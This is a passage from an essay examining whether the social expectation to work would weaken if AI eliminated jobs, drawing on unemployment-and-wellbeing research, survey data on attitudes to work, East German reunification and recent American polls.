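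According to the two Swiss findings, disapproval made people unhappy but also got them back to work faster. If AI left them no jobs to go back to, disapproval would only make them unhappy.

### Why the local share of non-workers matters

Andrew Clark tested whether unemployment hurts less when it is common in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003). He used seven years of a British survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly and included a twelve-question test for psychological distress. Unemployed people reported less distress when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or others in their household were. The pattern held when he adjusted for lasting differences between individuals.

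This would be surprising if only money and job prospects mattered, because losing a job should then be worse where jobs are scarce, and worse still if your partner has lost one too. Clark's explanation is that the norm weakens when fewer people around you follow it. The Swiss study fits this reasonably well, since local unemployment had no clear effect on unemployed people's satisfaction once the researchers included a direct measure of the norm.

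The groups in Clark's study were all much smaller than a country. People feel the disapproval of those they know, so the national share of people out of work can be very misleading. Suppose a third of a country's people belong to circles in which 80% are out of work, and the other two-thirds to circles in which 5% are. The national share is 30%, but almost nobody belongs to a circle with a share close to that.

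In the earlier tipping model, where people privately gain $5 to $25 a day from quitting, the outcome depends on this difference. If the 30% were spread evenly, disapproval would cost someone without a job $21 a day. Only a fifth of people would gain enough to want to stay out of work, so the norm would recover. In the circles where 80% are out of work, disapproval costs $6 a day and 95% of people want to stay out, so the norm collapses. In the other circles, it costs $28.50 a day, more than anyone would gain by quitting, so the norm holds.

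Differences between social circles may also grow over time. Clark found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to stay unemployed. Where joblessness is common it hurts less, so people have less reason to escape it, and it stays common. Unemployed people also tend to mix with one another, and Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that many do so to avoid stigma. Spending time with people who don't judge them makes their lives easier but doesn't change the norm among their former colleagues.

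But few people can separate themselves completely. A man whose friends have all stopped working may still have a sister who asks every Christmas when he will get a job. The circles also share a government. In the example, two-thirds of people belong to circles that still work, and they could vote to make benefits depend on looking for work. As in the Swiss referendum, people who hold to the norm would then decide the rules for those who have given it up.

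### Differences between men and women, and between countries

Losing a job generally harms men's wellbeing more than women's. In the German study, men who retired from long-term unemployment gained about 0.4 points more than similar men who retired from a job. For women with no earlier spells of unemployment, the difference was close to zero. Clark's finding that unemployment hurts less when others are unemployed too was also far stronger for men.

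Chan and colleagues suggest that men face more pressure to have a job and learn less about filling other respected roles, such as caring for relatives. Another German study in their review found that living with a partner made unemployment harder for men and easier for women. A woman at home may be able to tell others, and herself, that she is looking after the family. If men get less credit for saying the same, the expectation to have a job could weaken for women well before it does for men. Bostrom's schooling for leisure might then help most by teaching boys that there are other ways to be useful or admirable.

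Comparisons between countries give conflicting results. A meta-analysis of 29 studies, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that unemployment does more harm in countries with a stronger work norm. But *Employment status and subjective well-being*, which used a direct measure of the norm in 45 European countries, found that the strength of the norm made no difference to unemployed men or women. The results may conflict partly because national averages hide large local differences, such as those between neighbouring Swiss communities.

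The 45-country study found that disabled men without jobs were worse off where the norm was stronger. This is a bad sign for people who lose their jobs to AI, because a disability is about as good a reason for not working as anyone can have, and these men still seem to have suffered for it.

In another study in the Google DeepMind review, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Americans may attach more shame to losing a job, but they also have weaker safety nets. Savings protected American workers but made no difference to Europeans, which suggests that money was a large part of the problem.

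### Who is losing work now

The job losses that people currently connect with AI are concentrated in offices. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

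The report attributes the gap to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs. It names AI only as a possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

Payroll records give stronger evidence that AI is involved. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after adjusting for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces people's work instead of helping them do it.

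Such losses would fall mostly on graduates. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that about 63% of employed young American graduates work in professional, management, business and financial occupations, compared with 17% of young workers without degrees. Graduates' friends are often graduates too, so joblessness could become common in some social circles while electricians of the same age hardly noticed it.

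Nothing like that has happened yet. The missing jobs are about 4.5% of the white-collar jobs the old trend would have produced, and many of the people who would have filled them have presumably found other work. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a café has less status than she hoped for, but she still meets the expectation that adults should have a job. For now, most people who can't find work are surrounded by people who have it, which is when failing to meet that expectation should hurt most.

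People who are never hired may also get less sympathy than people who are laid off. If a factory closes, everyone in town knows why its workers have no jobs. A 23-year-old who sends out two hundred applications and hears nothing can't point to an event like that, and relatives may suspect that he isn't trying. Most of his parents' generation have kept their jobs, so his family is likely to judge him by the old norm even if his friends don't. Some research also finds that unemployment early in life does especially lasting damage to wellbeing.

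Women may lose more of these jobs than men. Stoller (2026) reports in *The rules of getting ahead are changing in the AI era* that men are gaining more ground than women in jobs exposed to AI. If the earlier findings hold, women would on average suffer less from the stigma but would need the lost income just as much.

### When many people lose their jobs together

Clark's results somewhat weaken the objection from unevenness. If AI eliminates enough jobs in a place, people there may stop blaming one another for being unemployed, and the norm of working should do less harm as job losses spread. The harm would be worst early on, when few people are out of work.

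*Do local unemployment rates modify the effect of individual labour market status* (2013) used the same British survey over a longer period, from 1991 to 2008. It confirmed that high local unemployment gives unemployed people some protection from distress, but they were still substantially more distressed than people with secure jobs.

Shared joblessness does not replace lost pay, which was the largest factor in the Australian study. It may also do little for people's health. Even in Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures had a death rate 79% higher in the year of the job loss and 11% higher twenty years later. Chan and colleagues report that job loss raises mortality more where local unemployment is high. People who lose their jobs in such places may feel less ashamed but still face a greater risk of death. A universal income would address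 the lost pay, provided that the owners of AI did not keep most of the gains.

Clark found that other people's unemployment often also lowered the wellbeing of those who still had jobs. These workers may fear for their jobs, feel guilty about keeping them, or stay in ones they dislike because they no longer dare to leave.

Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2010), in *Boon or bane?*, used German data to argue that the effect of regional unemployment on people's wellbeing depends more on how secure their job prospects are than on whether they currently have a job. High regional unemployment strongly reduced the wellbeing of men with good prospects, employed or not. It did less harm to men with insecure jobs and unemployed men with poor prospects, and may even have helped some of them. There was no clear pattern among women.

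One reading is that a man who expects to lose his job is relieved that he wouldn't be the only one. If so, AI could weaken the norm among people who are still working, once enough of them think they might be next. But insecure workers could also become harsher towards people on benefits, particularly if their own taxes paid for those benefits. The German results concern how men felt about their own lives, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

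Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to prevent this situation by aiming for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

Some evidence suggests that public jobs can do lasting good. The Civilian Conservation Corps gave young American men work on conservation projects during the Great Depression. According to a study that Chan and colleagues cite, taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%.

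Sperling's plan would spare people the stigma of being out of work while most others have jobs. It would also keep nearly every adult among people who work, so the norm of working would be unlikely to weaken. A government that wanted a leisure culture in the long run might still choose the plan, because a 23-year-old who can't find a job has to live with the attitudes people have now.

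## How fast attitudes to work change

The objection from slowness is that values change over generations, while technology can change within years. A woman who is 30 today has spent most of her life preparing for work or doing it. If she lost her job to AI at 35, her income and daily routine might change within months, but she and her friends would still have grown up believing that able adults should work. Even if everyone lost their jobs to AI on the same day and the state replaced their pay, many might feel for the rest of their lives that they ought to have a job.

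### Values that form in youth

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart developed the best-known theory of this kind of delay, beginning with *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971). He restated its two hypotheses in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008).

Inglehart's *scarcity hypothesis* is that people give priority to their most pressing needs. They want food and safety above all when these are scarce, and care more about belonging, esteem and self-expression once they are plentiful. This is close to Bostrom's premise that values follow conditions. Inglehart's *socialisation hypothesis* is that people's basic values mostly reflect the conditions they grew up in and change little in adulthood. If both are right, a society that becomes rich changes its values mainly as people who grew up poor die and people who grew up secure replace them. Inglehart expected it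 to take 15 or 20 years for the first children of a prosperous era to reach voting age.

He tested this by asking people which goals mattered most for their country. "Materialists" chose goals such as fighting crime and inflation, while "post-materialists" chose goals such as free speech and more say at work. In six West European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among the youngest adults, post-materialists were slightly ahead.

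Inglehart followed each birth cohort through surveys up to 2006 and found that people did not tend to become more materialist as they aged. If young people had done so, society as a whole would not have changed. High inflation made every cohort more materialist, but only temporarily. Across the six countries, there were four times as many materialists as post-materialists in the early 1970s, but slightly more post-materialists than materialists by 2006.

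The shift then tapered off, and people born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than those born in the decade before. Inglehart's explanation was that life had stopped becoming more secure, because most people's real incomes had hardly grown, governments had cut welfare and many young people were unemployed. In his theory, values depend on whether people feel secure, which depends on more than average income. This could lengthen the delay in Bostrom's scenario. A teenager whose older sister can't find a job may grow up anxious about money even if machines are making the country much richer. On this theory, values would start to change only among children who grew up after incomes had become reliable.

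Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, disputed the role of early security. They found that economic conditions at the time of the interview affected people's answers, but conditions in their youth had no significant effect. They attributed younger cohorts' greater post-materialism to education. The cohorts' stability doesn't settle this dispute, since most people finish their education young and keep it for life. If Duch and Taylor are right, waiting for prosperous children to grow up might achieve little by itself, and Bostrom's proposal to change schools would matter more.

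Neither side measured the work norm. The closest evidence in Inglehart's paper comes from comparing countries. In countries where people put more weight on survival, they were also more likely to say that hard work is one of the most important things to teach a child and that leisure is not very important. They also tended to rank a good income and a safe job above a feeling of accomplishment and pleasant colleagues. This last pattern suggests that people who feel secure may want different things from work without wanting to work less.

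### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose that people spend 60 years as adults and that each year's newcomers are equally numerous. One adult in sixty then dies each year and a new one takes their place. If 70% of the oldest adults think everyone should work but only 30% of the newest do, with the generations between them evenly spaced, the average moves by

40 points ÷ 60 years = 0.67 points a year

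That is 10 points in 15 years, provided each new cohort continues the trend. If newcomers stay at 30%, the change gradually slows, because the people who die are less and less attached to the norm.

Western attitudes to homosexuality offer a rough check on this arithmetic. In 1981, 75% of people aged 65 and over in five West European countries said that homosexuality was never justifiable, compared with 34% of those aged 18 to 24, according to Inglehart. With a gap of 41 points, generational replacement should have lowered the average by about 17 points in 25 years. The average fell by 23 points, from 44% to 21%, so replacement could explain most of the change but probably not all.

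A sudden arrival of abundance would take longer to have an effect, because at first no new adults would have grown up with it. Suppose that 80% of adults hold the work norm when abundance arrives, and that 40% of people who grow up afterwards will hold it. If nobody changes their mind as an adult and the first of these children come of age after 15 years, support for the norm is still 80% at that point. It falls to 70% after 30 years and reaches 50% only after 60 years, when the woman who lost her job at 35 would be 95.

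This calculation is the strongest support for the objection, but it depends on adults never changing their minds.

### Work in richer countries and younger generations

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about work since 1981. Its latest complete wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and another World Values Survey wave, which began in January 2024, was due to run through 2026. King's College London's *What the world thinks about work* (2023) compares 24 countries. The table gives the percentages who called work important in their own lives and who agreed with three statements about it:

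| Country | Work is important in my life | Work should always come first | Work is a duty towards society | People who don't work turn lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 87 | 92 | 94 | 89 |
| Nigeria | 97 | 83 | 90 | 87 |
| China | 89 | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| Russia | 74 | 35 | 47 | 63 |
| Japan | 81 | 10 | 58 | 65 |
| Norway | 92 | 56 | 86 | 54 |
| Sweden | 94 | 33 | 71 | 32 |
| United States | 80 | 28 | 59 | 44 |
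| United Kingdom | 73 | 22 | 60 | 40 |

The statement about laziness comes closest to the work norm because it is about how people judge others. A much smaller share of people agree with it in Sweden, Britain and the United States than in Egypt, Nigeria or China, as one would expect from Bostrom's premise. People in rich countries are also generally less likely to put work before spare time.

Norway is an exception. It is one of the richest countries in the world and shares its oil wealth widely, yet 86% of Norwegians call work a duty towards society, almost as many as in Nigeria and far more than the 47% in Russia, which is much poorer than Norway. The Norwegian view may reflect the fair-play complaint about freeloaders, since workers' taxes pay for most of the country's generous welfare state.

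Almost all Swedes say work matters in their own lives, but they are the least likely of all to think that people without jobs turn lazy. People can evidently care deeply about their own work and still think well of people who have none. This is encouraging for Bostrom, because the work norm could loosen without people first having to stop enjoying their jobs.

Trends over time are less consistent. In Britain, the share who thought it would be good if people placed less importance on work rose from 26% in 1981 to 43% in 2022, with similar rises in Canada and Germany. But the share of Britons who called work a duty towards society also rose, from 49% in 1999 to 59% in 2022. The share who thought that people without jobs turn lazy rose from 43% in 1999 to 54% in 2009, then fell to 40% in 2022. These swings are too quick to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones, and the 2009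 peak came during a recession, when more people were living on benefits.

The share of Canadians who said that work should always come first fell from 44% to 19% between 2000 and 2020, or 1.25 percentage points a year. For younger generations replacing older ones to explain the whole fall, the newest adults would have to be 75 points less likely to agree than the oldest. Changes in how the survey reached people may account for part of the drop, but many Canadians probably changed their minds.

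British millennials also seem to have changed their attitudes to work. In 2009, 41% of them said that work should always come first, and in 2022 only 14% did. Some generational samples contain as few as 130 people, so each figure is uncertain by up to about nine points, but the fall is much larger than that. Many of these people had children in between, which may have made them value time off more. By 2022 their answers were close to those of Generation X (17%) and Generation Z (19%), while 43% of people born before 1945 still put work first.

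Adults' attitudes can also change back. The share of British baby boomers who wanted people to place less importance on work rose from 25% in 1981 to 56% in 1999, then fell to 34% by 2022. The 1999 question was worded slightly differently, which may have exaggerated the peak. Even so, a survey showing that today's young adults are relaxed about work is weak evidence of what they will think at fifty.

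### East Germans after reunification

In October 1990, East Germany joined West Germany and adopted its political and economic system almost at once. Few other events have changed so many people's circumstances so abruptly, so reunification is a useful comparison for a sudden arrival of abundance.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, studied how quickly East Germans' attitudes to the state moved towards those of West Germans. East and West Germany had similar incomes before the war, and the border between them depended on the Allied armies' positions and their governments' agreements. Differences that appeared later were therefore probably due to 45 years of communism. In 1997 and 2002, a large German survey asked people whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for families and for people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of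 care.

In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to want the state to provide financial security. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. If it kept narrowing at the same pace, it would close between 20 and 40 years after reunification.

The pattern by age supports Inglehart's idea that upbringing matters. East Germans born after 1975, who were children or teenagers when the Berlin Wall fell, were 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans of the same age to favour the state. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points.

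When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln looked only at people who had answered in both years, the gap still narrowed, but by about a third less. They concluded that about two-thirds of the convergence came from adults changing their minds and the rest from younger people replacing older ones.

If the work norm behaved similarly, it would weaken much faster than in the earlier calculation. Replacement lowers support by 0.67 points a year in that calculation, so adults changing their minds would lower it by about another 1.33 points a year, and they could start at once instead of waiting 15 years. Support would then fall from 80% to 50% in a little over twenty years instead of sixty. The woman who lost her job at 35 would be in her late fifties by then.

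That may be too optimistic, because the convergence in Germany later slowed. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, added answers from 2017 and found that a difference remained 27 years after reunification. *East and West Germans show preference for different government systems* (2023), a summary of their research, reports that 48% of East Germans thought the state should support families financially, compared with 35% of West Germans. Perhaps convergence slowed because the people who found it easiest to change their minds had done so early.

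They also found that parents pass their views on. Germans born between 1990 and 1999 grew up after East German communism had ended, but those with at least one East German parent were significantly more likely to want the state to support families and the elderly. If children who grew up with abundance took half of their attitude to work from their parents, 60% of them would hold the norm instead of 40%, and generational replacement would change attitudes half as fast.

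The comparison has limits. East Germans still had economic reasons to want state support, since incomes in the East were about a fifth lower than in the West and unemployment was about twice as high. The researchers adjusted for income and other circumstances, and estimated that money flowing to poorer regions explained about a quarter of the difference. People who no longer needed to work might have fewer reasons of this kind to keep their old attitude. Opinions about pensions may also be easier to give up than opinions about one's own worth, because they are less personal.

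### How the old and the young stopped working

Bostrom's examples of retirement and childhood show that not working can become respectable, but the change took a long time. Germany introduced a national old-age pension in 1889, initially from age 70. Britain followed in 1908 and the United States in 1935. Roughly three-quarters of American men over 65 were in the labour force in 1880, a little under half in 1950 and about one in six in 1990.

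These figures measure behaviour, and there were no opinion surveys in 1880 on whether people looked down on a 66-year-old who didn't work. People may have accepted retirement well before most could afford it. Early pensions were small, and many people died before they qualified. Retirement took a century to become common, so attitudes to it probably took no longer than that to change.

Britain's first pension law also excluded people who had habitually failed to work when they were able to. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that people still often see retirement as earned by paying one's dues. On this view, retirement rewards people for following the work norm, so people could accept it without abandoning the norm. A 25-year-old living on dividends from machines would not have earned their leisure in this way.

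Exempting children from work took about as long and came with a similar condition. Britain banned children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, made school compulsory up to age ten in 1880, and raised the leaving age to 14 in 1918 and to 16 in 1972. Children stopped earning wages, but adults did not let them be idle. They had to attend school, do as they were told and prepare for a job.

The two exemptions are still useful precedents because people accept them readily now that they exist. The long-term unemployed Germans who became happier on retiring did not need a generation to adjust to their new status. Governments might be able to extend an exemption faster than they could create one, for example by lowering the pension age a few years at a time as machines took over more work. People would probably accept this most easily for those in their fifties who had already worked for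 thirty years. But it would help young graduates least, and they are currently having the most trouble getting hired.

### A quick change in Greece

Norms unrelated to work have sometimes changed within a decade. *World Values Survey* (2026), a report by diaNEOsis, the research organisation that ran the latest survey in Greece, compares the answers of 1,200 people in spring 2025 with those from 2017. The share of Greeks who did not want homosexual neighbours fell from one in three in 2017 to 19.2% in 2025.

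The replacement of adults who die by newcomers cannot alone explain a fall of that size. About 13% of adults die and are replaced in eight years. Even if everyone who died had objected to homosexual neighbours and none of the newcomers did, the figure would have fallen by only about 13 points. Some surviving adults must have changed their minds, or at least their answers, and probably many did.

The question resembles the work norm in that it is about accepting people who break a traditional rule. But growing wealth is unlikely to have caused the change in Greece, which spent much of this period recovering from a debt crisis. Its parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2024 after years of campaigning. The Greek case shows that adults can drop a norm quickly, but not that abundance would make them do so. Accepting a gay neighbour also costs nothing, whereas workers may think they are paying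 to support people who don't work.

Attitudes can also change quickly in the other direction. diaNEOsis reports that the share of Greeks who think a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl rose from 8% to 16% over the same eight years. If attitudes to work can loosen within a decade, they could tighten again just as fast, perhaps after a recession or a public argument about benefits.

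### What people expect of life without work

Recent American polls suggest that most people do not look forward to a world without jobs. In the most direct survey, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to consider a world where AI and robots do almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, published the results in December 2025. Chan and colleagues report that 67% said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

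Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which one option was that it would be good for people to be free to pursue their interests. Younger people and non-voters were more likely than others to choose it, but fewer than 30% of either group did. Respondents also preferred a government jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Yet when asked who should own the robots and AI systems, they most often answered that every citizen should own an equal share.

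If young adults believe almost as strongly as their grandparents that people need jobs, replacing one generation with the next will hardly lower the 67%. A larger fall would require adults to change their minds, or children who have yet to form a view to reach a different one.

The answer also doesn't quite express the work norm, because someone can believe that people need jobs for their own good and pity a neighbour without one rather than disapprove of him. Pity would be kinder, though it can also be unpleasant for the neighbour to live with.

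In a later Blue Rose Research survey, reported in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54% of 6,594 people wanted the government to give priority to "creating good-paying jobs" for workers who lose theirs to AI. Only 17% preferred direct income support, 15% wanted neither and 14% were unsure. Harris and Trump voters differed little, with 57% and 51% choosing jobs.

*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismisses this report as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, citing its last slide, which compares how well different messages about AI increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to look closely at the wording. "Good-paying jobs" sounds more attractive than having the government "give people money directly", and the question leaves out who would pay and whether the jobs would be useful. Still, wording alone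 seems unlikely to explain a three-to-one lead.

In August, Reuters (2025) reported similar unease in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. For *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), Change Research asked nearly 1,000 registered voters to write in their own words about how people should earn a living and find purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work. Many suggested caring for others or skilled trades, but some were less attached to jobs and questioned whether earned income should remain central.

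These polls are reasonable evidence of what Americans believe now and which policies they might vote for, but much weaker evidence of how the same people would feel after ten years without needing a job. Respondents live in a world where nearly everyone works, so when they imagine one where nobody does, they may be picturing today's unemployment, with its money worries and disapproving relatives. The British millennials who put work first in 2009 would probably not have predicted how few of them would say so in 2022.

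Better evidence would come from asking people how they expect to feel about not working, then asking how they feel once they have stopped. Researchers could start with people approaching retirement, and also ask how they judge others who don't work. The results would still only cover people who had earned their retirement by working.

People's forecasts could also affect the outcome, even if they are wrong. If voters expect to be miserable without jobs, they may choose a jobs guarantee over a universal income, and most of them would never find out whether they could have been happy without a job.
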